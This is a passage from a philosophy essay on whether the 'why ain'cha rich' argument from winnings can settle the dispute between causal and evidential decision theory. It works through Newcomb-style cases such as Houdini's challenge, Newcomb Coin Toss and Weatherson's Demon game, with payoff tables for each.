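Bales finds the same fault in an argument *for* CDT. The argument starts from the premise that rational choice depends on the difference one's decisions make, adds that making a difference is a matter of causation or counterfactual dependence, and concludes that CDT is correct. Evidentialists can accept the first premise, but they dispute the second, and assuming it without argument amounts to assuming CDT.

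A deadlock leaves CDT as well supported as it was before the winnings were compared, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is rational. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden agree that the original argument ends in deadlock, and they designed a decision problem called Houdini's challenge to avoid that deadlock. But Bales suggests that if difference making is central enough to practical rationality, there may be no neutral way to settle the dispute.

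### A predictor who changes sides

Lewis had reached a similar standoff by asking whether one-boxers must accept the two-boxers' excuse that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality. He avoids "rewards" because it would suggest that the irrational choice causes the payment. Gibbard and Harper had concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. If everyone had to accept this conclusion, one-boxers would have to admit that their money doesn't show that they chose rationally. Lewis found, with regret, that they can consistently reject it.

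One-boxers can reject the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality, because a follower of EDT treats the good news an option would bring as a reason to choose it. If she expects the predictor to have richly pre-rewarded one option and not the other, that option is rational by her standard. A predictor could still enrich people who choose irrationally by that standard if he kept his policy secret. But two-boxers can't claim that the predictor took them by surprise, since they know before they choose that their box is probably empty.

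Lewis proves the point by imagining that the predictor now announces he will leave the million if and only if he foresees the choice that EDT calls irrational, whichever that is. If EDT calls neither choice irrational, he will never leave the million. Let *a* be the agent's credence in a full box given that she one-boxes, and *b* her credence in a full box given that she two-boxes. EDT calls one-boxing irrational if *a* is less than *b* + 0.001, two-boxing irrational if *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, and neither irrational if *a* equals *b* + 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, these cases work out as follows.

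| Choice supposed to be irrational | Who gets the million | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) | Choice that is then irrational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | Predicted one-boxers | $990,000 | $11,000 | Two-boxing |
| **Neither** | Nobody | $0 | $1,000 | One-boxing |
| **Two-boxing** | Predicted two-boxers | $10,000 | $991,000 | One-boxing |

In every row, the last entry contradicts the first. Nobody can carry out the announced policy, because announcing it would make the pre-rewarded choice rational. The original predictor doesn't have this problem with CDT, because one-boxing has a U value $1,000 lower than two-boxing whatever he announces.

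Lewis also answers an objection to the first row. Suppose the agent reasons that she will do whatever EDT calls rational, so there is almost certainly no million for her and she should take both boxes. If she is certain that she won't one-box, then *a* is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a credence of zero. The contradiction would disappear, and the predictor could carry out his policy. Lewis replies that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do. She must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow, most plausibly the standard in this case. The objection therefore can't rest on her being certain that she will do what EDT calls rational.

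*Poor one-boxers* presents the case of its pensioners, among whom the two-boxers are richer, as a near miss. But Lewis's proof is about pre-rewards that raise an option's evidential score, and the pension doesn't do this.

The proof explains why evidentialists find the opportunity defence unconvincing. Among people with the same evidence, those who follow EDT can expect to do at least as well as anyone else, so they never need the defence in that comparison, while followers of CDT do need it in the original Newcomb's problem.

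### Horgan's stalemate

In 1985 Horgan gave up hope that his case for backtracking would persuade two-boxers. He had wanted them to defend the standard reading of "would" without relying on counterfactuals, but he came to see that a two-boxer can refuse. She can treat the standard reading and the advice to take both boxes as one position and simply accept it. Craig objects that a justification for how to read counterfactuals shouldn't rely on them. The demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that backtracking conditionals should guide choice.

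Horgan found the same impasse in the idea of what is in an agent's power. The blogger thiagovscoelho quotes two of Horgan's arguments about a predictor who is certain to be right.

- **For two-boxing.** If the opaque box is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. She gets the larger sum by taking both boxes in either case.
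- **For one-boxing.** The agent knows, without knowing which option she will choose, that she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. She therefore has no power to make the prediction false, and the better of the two results in her power comes from taking one box.

The argument for two-boxing compares what a chooser could get from the same boxes, as causal fairness requires, while the argument for one-boxing compares what people who choose differently actually get. "Power" needs the same analysis as "making a difference", so replacing one phrase with the other does not help settle the dispute.

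Horgan tried to make the one-boxer's notion of power more vivid with the example of a hungry prisoner who will be executed the next day. The transparent box contains a delicious meal. The opaque box contains a note that will free the prisoner if the predictor foresaw that he would take only that box. The prisoner is certain that the prediction is correct. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box."

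Perhaps they would, but the prisoner's choice no more affects the note than the agent's choice affects the million. thiagovscoelho replies that a frightening alternative may make a wrong choice easier to forgive without making it right. Craig thinks the case shows that two-boxers follow a principle that can get them killed. But a two-boxer will say that the prisoner was doomed once the predictor omitted the note, so he may as well have dinner. The case is the "why ain'cha rich" argument with lives in place of money, and it leaves the two sides in the same deadlock.

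In *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan went further and called Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason". On this view, maximising expected utility and taking the dominant option are both genuine norms of rationality, and here they conflict. This is a stronger claim than deadlock, because in a deadlock one side may still be right. Horgan still takes one box, because he would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being the sort of person for whom the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

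### Grounds outside Newcomb's problem

Bales's argument shows that we can't use the winnings to determine which analysis of difference making is correct, but we could still test the analyses on cases that involve neither predictors nor prizes. For example, we don't think that pushing a barometer needle makes a difference to the weather, or that praying over a sealed envelope makes a difference to the exam results inside it. Someone who uses such cases to support the causal analysis, and then argues from it to CDT, has not assumed CDT at the start. Bales's complaint applies only to people who assume the causal analysis without argument.

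These cases count against the evidential analysis more than against the functional one. The functional analysis also implies that the needle makes no difference to the weather, because nothing in the weather models the reasoning of whoever pushes it. It differs from the causal analysis only when two things compute the same function, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's twins. Such cases rarely come up in everyday speech, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the agent makes a difference to a box that somebody filled by modelling her.

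An evidentialist could give up the phrase "makes a difference" and keep her theory. She would say that rational choice depends on what a decision is evidence for, and that a comparison is fair if the agents differ only in their decisions and in what those decisions are evidence for. She could no longer use everyday talk about making a difference to support her theory. She would also have to explain why evidence should have this role, which is harder than appealing to a phrase both sides already use.

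Price and Liu would question whether the causal analysis can have independent support. If their subjectivist is right that the rationality of a choice determines what it causes, the deadlock returns. A defender of CDT can avoid the deadlock by using random assignment to identify causes. She still has to persuade an evidentialist that causes should guide choice, and for this she can use only general examples and arguments. That is harder than pointing to two-boxers' empty boxes, but she could succeed.

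### From a fair comparison to an irrational choice

If a two-boxer grants evidential fairness for the sake of argument, the comparison between $990,000 and $11,000 meets the criterion. But the criterion is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not settle whether the two-boxers chose badly.

Averaging over many people removes luck, and the problem stipulates that the agents' beliefs about the predictor are accurate, but the argument still has to exclude other explanations of the gap. Wells supposes that the predictor scans people's brains for a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, and fills the box for everybody who has E. Wells thinks this explains the one-boxers' wealth in the same way that eye colour explains Blue's, and that the explanation doesn't need to involve the quality of their choices.

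The evidentialist can answer that one-boxing is evidence of having E, so exception (b) covers E as well as the money. But that only makes the difference in E permissible in a fair comparison; it doesn't make E an achievement. A student's pass also falls under exception (b), and it reflects well on her decision to study because studying led to it, whereas one-boxing doesn't lead to E in that way.

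The argument needs a further premise to get from a fair comparison to the conclusion that a choice is irrational. The premise could be, for instance, that when a comparison is fair, the choice with the higher foreseeable average is the rational one. On the evidential reading, this premise amounts to EDT, since that average is the option's evidential score, V. Someone who accepts the evidential reading, and that rational choice depends on the difference one's decisions make, will have little trouble accepting the premise. But she could derive EDT directly from those two beliefs, without looking at anybody's winnings.

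The two-boxers' $1,000 advantage shows that one-boxing is irrational only if we add a similar premise, that the rational choice is the one that pays more when the boxes' contents are the same. One-boxers deny this premise.

### Ahmed's defence and Schwarz's reply

Ahmed thinks the argument succeeds, calling it "a strong argument for one-boxing" in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He agrees that the agent would get more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the opaque box, but thinks this "looks beside the point". In his view, causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that such "would" claims matter, and hold on to it despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who pay attention to these claims end up poorer.

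In a blog post on that chapter of the book, Schwarz replies that practical rationality is about making the best of one's actual circumstances. Schwarz agrees that before the prediction, one would do better to become someone who ignores the "would" claims, but that choice isn't available in Newcomb's problem. When followers of CDT and EDT face the same boxes, those who follow CDT always leave with $1,000 more. Schwarz adds that evidentialists give up a guaranteed $1,000 because of their own intuition that what matters is what *will* happen if they choose an option.

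The word "empirical" also suggests more than the evidence supports. The winnings come from imagined repetitions of the problem. As Wells observes, nobody has to run them, because the average winnings follow from the problem's description. Two-boxers accept those averages, so actual trials wouldn't give them a new reason to change their minds.

Schwarz also uses an example from Frank Arntzenius to show that averages can count against EDT. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever she hears, since winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. According to Schwarz, CDT recommends the Yankees.

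| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always bets on the Yankees** | +$1 in 90 games of 100 | −$2 in 10 games of 100 | +$0.70 |
| **Always bets on the Red Sox** | +$2 in 10 games of 100 | −$1 in 90 games of 100 | −$0.70 |

Here a follower of CDT can point to the overall averages and ask the evidentialist why she isn't rich, which reverses their usual roles. The evidentialist answers that people who were told they would win should be compared only with others who were told the same, and in each of the two middle columns the Red Sox bettor does better. Ahmed defends this answer by saying that a result is *foreseeable*, in the relevant sense, only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, likewise object that the example averages over the wrong population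 of acts, and they also consider the example subtly incoherent.

This reply is consistent with evidential fairness, because what the predictor tells the agent is part of her evidence before she bets. Schwarz accepts that EDT doesn't "foreseeably" do worse here in Ahmed's sense, but asks why we should judge a theory by that standard. An argument for EDT that adopts this standard already assumes EDT.

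For Schwarz, whether a comparison is fair depends on what counts as two people facing the same choice. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, while Schwarz groups them by the relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box. Followers of FDT group more broadly, so that someone who sees a full transparent box and someone who sees an empty one can count as facing the same problem. Ahmed objects that nobody has justified Schwarz's kind of grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of Ahmed's and FDT's groupings, and concludes that "why ain'cha rich" arguments between decision rules always beg the question.

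Schwarz is right that in Newcomb's problem, where the groupings disagree about who does better, the winnings persuade only people who have already chosen a grouping. But this is not true in every case. In Coin Toss, all three groupings put Watson, who takes the box free, an average of $3,000 a month ahead of Dudley, so followers of all three theories can use the winnings to criticise a rule that recommends paying for the box.

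## Decision problems designed to break the deadlock

Everyone can accept the comparison of winnings in Coin Toss, because it is fair on both the causal and the evidential reading of "makes a difference". But CDT and EDT recommend the same choice there, so comparing winnings can't show which theory is better. Breaking the deadlock would require a problem in which the comparison is equally fair but followers of the two theories choose differently. Philosophers on both sides have tried to construct one.

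### Houdini's challenge

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines theories, such as CDT, on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. In *Death in Damascus*, for example, the more confident you are that you will go to one city, the better the other one looks.

Their argument against CDT uses a problem Bales calls Houdini's challenge. Houdini predicts your behaviour perfectly and has filled three crates according to which one he expects you to take. You may take one. The argument depends mainly on the order of the payoffs in each column.

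| | Houdini predicted A | Houdini predicted B | Houdini predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking A** | $1,000,000 | Same as B | $0 |
| **Taking B** | More than A | Same as A | $0 |
| **Taking C** | Irrelevant to the argument | More than A or B | $0 |

Hare and Hedden claim that a rational, self-aware agent would not take crate C, but would take it if CDT were true. They conclude that CDT is false. They support the claim about CDT by eliminating the crates one at a time.

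1. Crate B pays more than A if Houdini predicted A, and the same otherwise. A self-aware follower of CDT therefore becomes certain that she won't take A.
2. Houdini is never wrong, so she also becomes certain that he didn't predict A, and she ignores the left-hand column.
3. In the other two columns, C pays more than B if Houdini predicted B, and the same if he predicted C. She becomes certain that she won't take B.
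4. Only C remains. She expects to take it and doesn't surprise herself, so she takes an empty crate.

The last step is weaker than it looks. Let *a* and *b* be her credences that Houdini predicted A and B. Let *m* be the extra money in B if he predicted A, and *n* the extra money in C if he predicted B. Then

U(B) − U(A) = *a* × *m*,

and once *a* is zero,

U(C) − U(B) = *b* × *n*.

When *b* has fallen to zero as well, she is certain that all three crates are empty, and all three have the same score. CDT then permits her to take C but no longer ranks it above the other two. C differs from them only in that she is certain she will take it. Bales grants the elimination for the sake of argument and disputes the other premise, that a rational agent would not take C.

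Hare and Hedden support that premise by pointing out that people who take A get $1,000,000, while people who take C get nothing. They accept that the same kind of argument leads to a stalemate in Newcomb's problem, where causal fairness favours two-boxers and evidential fairness favours one-boxers. But they argue that in this case only evidential fairness favours one group. People who take C face three empty crates that they can't influence, so they would have got nothing whatever they took. On the causal reading their choices are all equally good, so nothing offsets the evidential case for A.

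Bales replies that the deadlock arises because the winnings count against CDT only for someone who has already rejected causal fairness, not because the two readings favour opposite choices. If causal fairness is correct, people who took C did as well as they could, and a tie is no criticism of them. Hare and Hedden need evidential fairness, which a follower of CDT rejects, to say that these people chose worse than those who took A.

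Bales is right, and the tie is also less complete than Hare and Hedden suggest, because it holds only for people with empty crates. Anyone who took A could have had more by taking B, so the people who got the million can still be faulted under causal fairness. Someone undecided between the two readings might still lean towards A, but only to the extent that she already thinks evidential fairness may be correct. The comparison between A and C is fair only on the evidential reading, so it doesn't break the deadlock.

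### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells takes the opposite side and tries to use winnings as an argument against EDT. Wells's problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor to Coin Toss, but the predictor does not influence the money.

1. As in Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it free.
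3. The predictor turns a light on or off, following the rules in the table below.
4. The agent may look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.
5. She buys the box or takes it free.

| | Predictor expects her to buy | Predictor expects her to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| **Check in the box** | A second fair coin decides | Light on |
| **Invoice in the box** | Light off | A second fair coin decides |

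Wells imagines two people who face this problem every month. Eva follows EDT, Casey follows CDT, and each knows she will still follow her theory when she chooses between buying and taking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and Eva sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the light could then be on only with a check in the box. She would gain $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000 for certain. If she takes it free, the predictor expected that instead. The light is then always on with a check and half the time with an invoice, so the probability of a check is 2/3, and the evidential score is

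2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667.

She therefore buys the box. If the light is off, taking the box free would mean a certain loss of $4,000, whereas buying it leaves a probability of 1/3 that she finds a check:

1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667.

She buys the box in this case too. But before she sees the light, she thinks a check and an invoice are equally likely whatever she does, and she hopes she will take the box for free.

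| What Eva knows | V(buying) | V(taking it free) |
|---|---|---|
| **The light is on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **The light is off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| **She hasn't seen the light** | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Eva can foresee that if she looks, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average, whereas if she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average. So she pays, and she would pay any fee below $3,000, much as followers of EDT in Viewcomb pay not to look inside the opaque box.

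Casey takes the box free whatever she sees. If her credence in a check is *x*, then

U(taking it free) = $6,000*x* − $4,000(1 − *x*) = $10,000*x* − $4,000

U(buying) = $3,000*x* − $7,000(1 − *x*) = $10,000*x* − $7,000.

Taking it free is always $3,000 better, and since the light can't change her choice, she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

| | Check in the box | Invoice in the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
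| **Eva pays the fee and takes the box free** | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Casey looks and takes the box free** | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

Wells gets the same averages with a predictor who is 99% accurate, but Eva's preference for buying after she has looked shrinks from $333 to about $224. Unlike Newcomb's problem, this one works only if the predictor is very accurate. If accuracy falls below about 96.8%, EDT also recommends taking the box for free after looking, and Eva can keep her $2,000.

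According to Wells, Casey and Eva have equal opportunities, so the best explanation of Casey's profit is that CDT gives rational advice and EDT doesn't. Two-boxers can now answer the taunt about their poverty by asking why followers of EDT end up poorer when the comparison is fair. Wells's argument doesn't contradict Lewis's proof that nobody can announce a policy of pre-rewarding whichever choice EDT calls irrational, because nobody in Newcomb Coin Toss pre-rewards any choice.

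#### Why the baseball bets were not enough

In Arntzenius's example of bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, followers of EDT had already seemed to lose money while followers of CDT gained it. Wells explains why that example fails even if the agent can pay a small fee beforehand to silence the predictor.

CDT recommends the Yankees after every announcement only if the agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Suppose the predictor tells Casey that she will lose her bet. Betting on the Yankees then has the higher causal score only if her credence that they will win is above 2/3. But if her bet will lose, the Yankees will win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox. So if she expects to follow CDT and bet on the Yankees, she must expect the Yankees to lose, and betting on the Red Sox then has the higher causal score.

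Since Casey can't rely on herself to bet on the Yankees every time, she pays the fee too and ends up no richer than Eva. In Newcomb Coin Toss, her beliefs about what she will choose can't change her decision, because taking the box for free is better whatever it contains.

### What the light changes

At the outset, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the box on either reading. The coin landed before the predictor made a forecast, and the forecast had no influence on the coin. In symbols,

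P(check | buying) = P(check | taking it free) = 0.5.

Eva and Casey both take the box free, so a perfect predictor expects this of both. The light is on in three quarters of the months for each of them, though Eva pays not to see it. Apart from her fee, everything that affects their money occurs equally often for both women. So by the looser test for averages, the comparison is fair on both readings, unlike a comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers.

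The choice becomes evidence about the box once the agent looks. If the light is on, the difference is

P(check | buying and light on) − P(check | taking it free and light on) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3,

and if it is off, the difference is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. The light depends on both the coin and the prediction, so seeing it links the two, just as food poisoning linked Fiona's lunch with her dinner. On the evidential reading, then, an agent who has looked makes a difference to whether the box contains a check. On the causal reading she still makes none.

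This matters when we compare people who looked and then bought the box with people who looked and then took it free.

| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looked and bought** | $3,000, in 25 months of 100 | −$3,667, in 75 months of 100 | −$2,000 |
| **Looked and took it free** | $2,667, in 75 months of 100 | −$4,000, in 25 months of 100 | +$1,000 |

Buyers do better in each column but worse overall, because they see the light off three times as often as on. An evidentialist compares people who saw the light in the same state, since that state is part of their evidence when they choose, and concludes that buying is better. A follower of CDT compares people with the same thing in their boxes, among whom buyers are always $3,000 worse off. So once the agent has looked at the light, the two sides are deadlocked again.

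It is therefore hard to say which of Eva's decisions was irrational. She never buys the box, and paying the fee is sensible for somebody who would buy the box if she looked. As Weatherson points out, a follower of CDT who expected to become a follower of EDT before the second stage would pay it too. If Eva is at fault, it must be for being disposed to buy the box after looking, and whether buying it would be a mistake depends on which of the two readings we adopt. Wells has found a comparison that is fair on both readings, but it compares whole months of conduct, and we can't use it to identify an irrational choice without choosing between the readings.

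The case still has some force because Eva can't say that Casey had better boxes, which is how two-boxers explain their own poverty. She has to admit that following EDT costs her money because she can't trust herself to do later what she now hopes she will do.

### Whether Eva only lacks self-control

An evidentialist may say that Eva's problem is that she can't bind herself. Suppose she could write instructions for a proxy to carry out without her being able to intervene. Following EDT, she would instruct the proxy to refuse to pay the fee and then take the box for free, and she would earn exactly what Casey earns. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued similarly about some other puzzles that bad results which arise only for people who can't bind themselves show only how useful that ability is.

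Wells finds this unsatisfactory because Casey can't bind herself either, and something the two women have in common can't explain why one of them is poorer. Wells does accept the weaker principle that it is unreasonable to blame any one theory for a bad result that *no* theory avoids without binding. But CDT avoids the bad result in this case without binding, so the principle doesn't protect EDT.

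This reply is good but limited, because followers of CDT sometimes want to bind themselves too, for example to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines them. Wells could answer that such a commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas Eva's fee has no effect on her box. This difference is real, but it matters more to followers of CDT than to evidentialists.

### Ahmed's reply to Wells

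Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. He argues that four different decision problems can be made from Wells's example. In each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though they typically also have better opportunities.

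The figures already given make this plausible. Among people who choose after seeing the light on, EDT followers average $3,000 and CDT followers $2,667. The EDT followers also have better opportunities, because with a perfect predictor every buyer who sees the light on has a check, while only two in three of those who take the box free have one. Among people who see the light off, EDT followers lose less and again have a check more often. If everyone must instead choose a complete plan at the start, followers of both theories plan to look and then take the box free, and both average $1,000.

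That leaves the decision about the fee. Here the advice depends on what the agent expects to do if she looks.

| | Average if she looks | Average if she pays the fee | Advice of both theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She would buy the box after looking** | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | Pay |
| **She would take it free after looking** | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | Look |

Eva belongs in the upper row and Casey in the lower one. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two have different evidence about their later choices when they decide whether to pay, so a comparison at that stage doesn't compare like with like. Two people in the same row would get the same advice from both theories and do equally well.

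Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can consistently make this complaint. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT thinks that the opaque box in front of her is empty, and a follower of EDT thinks that hers is full. If it is unfair to compare people with different beliefs about what they will do, it is unfair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers, and the "why ain'cha rich" argument fails in the very case its defenders designed it for.

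An evidentialist could try to distinguish the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's belief about the box depends on the choice she is making now, so exception (b) of the fairness criterion can cover it on the evidential reading. Paying the fee, by contrast, neither influences what Eva would do after looking nor gives her evidence about it. This answers Weatherson's objection if fairness is judged one decision at a time. The comparison between Eva and Casey is then unfair on both readings, because they differ in how they would later act. Over the whole month, however, buying after looking is part of what EDT recommends to Eva, and it would be strange to excuse the theory's results because she can predict its advice.

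### When followers of CDT distrust their later choices

Ahmed also claims that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off. A game show in his *Frustration and Delay* illustrates how this could happen. Contestants choose between two boxes, A and B, and win $1,000,000 if they choose contrary to a prediction. Before they choose, the host offers them $1,000. Accepting it doesn't affect whether the prediction is right, so it seems to be free money. Yet about a third of contestants, all of whom turn out to follow CDT, decline the offer and choose a box directly. They almost always leave with nothing.

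Their reasoning can be reconstructed from the causal score. A contestant's credence that the million is in A and her credence that it is in B add up to 1, so choosing at least one of the boxes now has a score of $500,000 or more. If she accepts the $1,000 and chooses later, she expects the predictor to have foreseen that choice, leaving her with only the $1,000. Choosing now therefore looks far better to her, although the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this choice too.

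Every contestant faces one full box and one empty one, so they all have equally good opportunities. On the causal reading, a contestant who turned down the offer would have been $1,000 richer if she had accepted it and then chosen the same box. On the evidential reading, contestants who accept can expect to leave about $1,000 richer than those who refuse. On both readings, comparing their winnings looks as fair as Wells's comparison of Eva with Casey.

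A defender of CDT can reply that the contestant acted sensibly given what she expected to do later, and that by CDT's standards she should have accepted the money if she could have bound herself to a particular box. Eva could make the same two replies about the $2,000 fee, so anyone who accepts them here should accept them from Eva too.

Ahmed has a more general argument of this kind, which Schwarz discusses in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The argument starts from a rule that two-boxers may find attractive, which forbids choosing an option when you know that a particular other option would leave you better off. One-boxing breaks this rule, since the agent knows she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Ahmed argues that any reason for accepting the rule is also a reason for extending it to *sequences* of choices.

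Ahmed then describes Newcomb Insurance, in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing her boxes, the agent makes a second choice. CDT recommends a pair of choices that leaves her worse off than another pair would, and she can know this in advance. He concludes that the original rule is "completely unmotivated".

A two-boxer could keep the rule for single choices by insisting that an agent controls only what she does now. But she would then have to judge Eva one choice at a time as well, and Wells's argument depends on the result of the whole sequence.

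### Coins and signals

Weatherson describes a game in which followers of EDT do worse than some followers of CDT. The game is meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint about unequal evidence. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the player, Chooser, sees the result. Chooser publicly plays Up or Down. A Demon then guesses how the coin landed and is rewarded for guessing correctly. The table shows Chooser's payoffs in units of utility.

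| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, and Chooser plays Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, and Chooser plays Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, and Chooser plays Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, and Chooser plays Down** | 0 | 44 |

Before the game starts, the Demon predicts almost perfectly what Chooser would do after heads and what she would do after tails. Nothing she does later can influence this prediction, but the Demon sees her play before guessing, so her play can influence the guess. If the Demon expects the same play after either result, or if her play is a surprise, the Demon guesses by tossing a coin.

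After heads, Chooser should play Up on any theory, because the worst result of Up is 40 and the best result of Down is 0. The Demon knows this. After tails, Chooser's expected payoffs depend on what the Demon predicted for that case.

| After tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser plays Up** | 34 | 40 |
| **Chooser plays Down** | 22 | 44 |

In the left-hand column, the Demon guesses at random, so Up averages (40 + 28) / 2 = 34 and Down averages (0 + 44) / 2 = 22. In the right-hand column, the Demon takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. A follower of EDT trusts the prediction, so she compares 34 with 44 and plays Down.

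CDT has no single answer, because neither option is better in both columns. By Lewis's formula, Up has the higher causal score if Chooser's credence that the Demon predicted Up is above 1/4. Weatherson distinguishes several modern versions of CDT that all recommend two-boxing but disagree here. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would play Down, as EDT recommends. Gallow adds up each row and plays Up, because its total is 74 (34 + 40) and Down's is 66 (22 + 44). Jack Spencer and Fusco allow either option. For James Joyce, the answer can depend on how likely Chooser thought she was to choose each option when she began to deliberate.

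The game therefore compares EDT with Gallow's version of CDT, and not with CDT in general.

| | Average after heads | Average after tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT: Up after heads, Down after tails** | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| **Gallow's version of CDT: always Up** | 220 | 34 | 127 |

Weatherson notes that after tails, players have the same beliefs whichever theory they follow. All of them know that they would have played Up after heads, and that the Demon knew this. So Ahmed can't object, as he did to Wells, that the players start with different evidence.

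But followers of EDT don't lose anything after tails, where they average 44 and followers of Gallow's theory average 34. On the evidential reading, where the prediction falls under exception (b), this comparison is fair and favours EDT. On the causal reading, the Demon's prediction has to be the same for the people we compare, and by that standard both groups did as well as they could. Playing Up after tails would have given followers of EDT 40, and playing Down would have given followers of Gallow's theory 22.

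All the money that followers of EDT miss out on comes from games in which the coin lands heads. Both groups play Up in those games, but followers of EDT average 40 and the other group averages 220, because the Demon has different expectations about what each group would have done after tails. Playing Up after heads doesn't influence those expectations or give Chooser any new evidence about them. If we judge each choice separately, comparing overall averages is therefore unfair on both readings.

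Weatherson is arguing only against using average winnings to support EDT, not against EDT itself. Suppose we replace the payoff of 400 with *x*. Followers of EDT still average 42, while followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + *x*) / 4, so EDT does better if *x* is below 60 and worse if *x* is above 60. Yet as long as *x* is positive, its size affects nobody's choice. Everyone plays Up after heads, and the theories disagree only about the decision after tails, which doesn't involve *x*.

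An evidentialist can explain her lower average here by insisting on a fair comparison for each choice. She then has to give up the shorter argument Ahmed and Price used against two-boxers, in which they inferred a better choice directly from a foreseeably better average.

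## Other standards of fair comparison: same choice, opportunity and wealth created

Bales's fairness criterion can't settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because followers of CDT and EDT interpret "makes a difference" differently. Some philosophers have proposed standards that leave the phrase out. Such a standard would end the deadlock if both sides could accept it and it still yielded a verdict on the winnings.

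### Facing the same choice

In Gallow's dialogue, the one-boxer Erica claims that her riches show she chose better than the two-boxer Chloe. Fred could see both prizes and left the smaller one behind. He went home richer than Erica, but she doesn't think he chose better than she did. She explains that winnings can be compared only among people who face the same choice, meaning that they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred and Erica had different evidence, because he knew that the larger prize was in front of him and she knew that hers was missing, whereas neither Erica nor Chloe could see into the opaque box. Gallow notes that Erica's view agrees with the one in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

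The standard gives sensible results in other cases. Blue and Green know their own eye colours, so they have different evidence and their fortunes aren't comparable. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options.

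The condition about probabilities is harder to apply. If Erica and Chloe must give a full box the same probability, their winnings aren't comparable, as Weatherson's answer to Ahmed suggested. Erica could instead require only that they agree on how likely a full box is *given* each option. But these conditional probabilities and the payoffs together determine the evidential score, V, so the standard is open to Schwarz's objection that it assumes EDT.

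It is also unclear whether to average over choices or over people, and Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case where this matters. Erica relies on averages because, over many repetitions, a person's average winnings will almost certainly be close to what she expected.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever the light is red, John may pay $1 to make sure it is red in any later round. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

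If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be seeing red only because he rigged the light earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although paying does nothing about the coin. CDT and FDT tell him to keep his dollar. (Some philosophers deny that John can treat the light as evidence in this way, and on their view EDT doesn't tell him to pay.)

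Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the case reveals a flaw in the "why ain'cha rich" defence of EDT. We can see such a flaw by counting 200 typical prisoners who never pay and 200 who always pay.

| | Prisoners who face torture | Red lights that mean torture | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never pay** | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 (90%) | $0 |
| **Always pay** | 100 of 200 | 189 of 218 (87%) | $1.09 |

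Each red light presents the same choice by Erica's standard. Those who pay face torture less often per choice but just as often per person, and they end up about a dollar poorer. The percentage per choice falls only because rigging the light adds nine red lights after heads and nine after tails. An evidentialist can answer that each person in Newcomb's problem chooses once, so counting choices and counting people give the same result. But she then needs a reason to count people in John's case, and counting people there gives a result that goes against EDT.

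### Having the same opportunity

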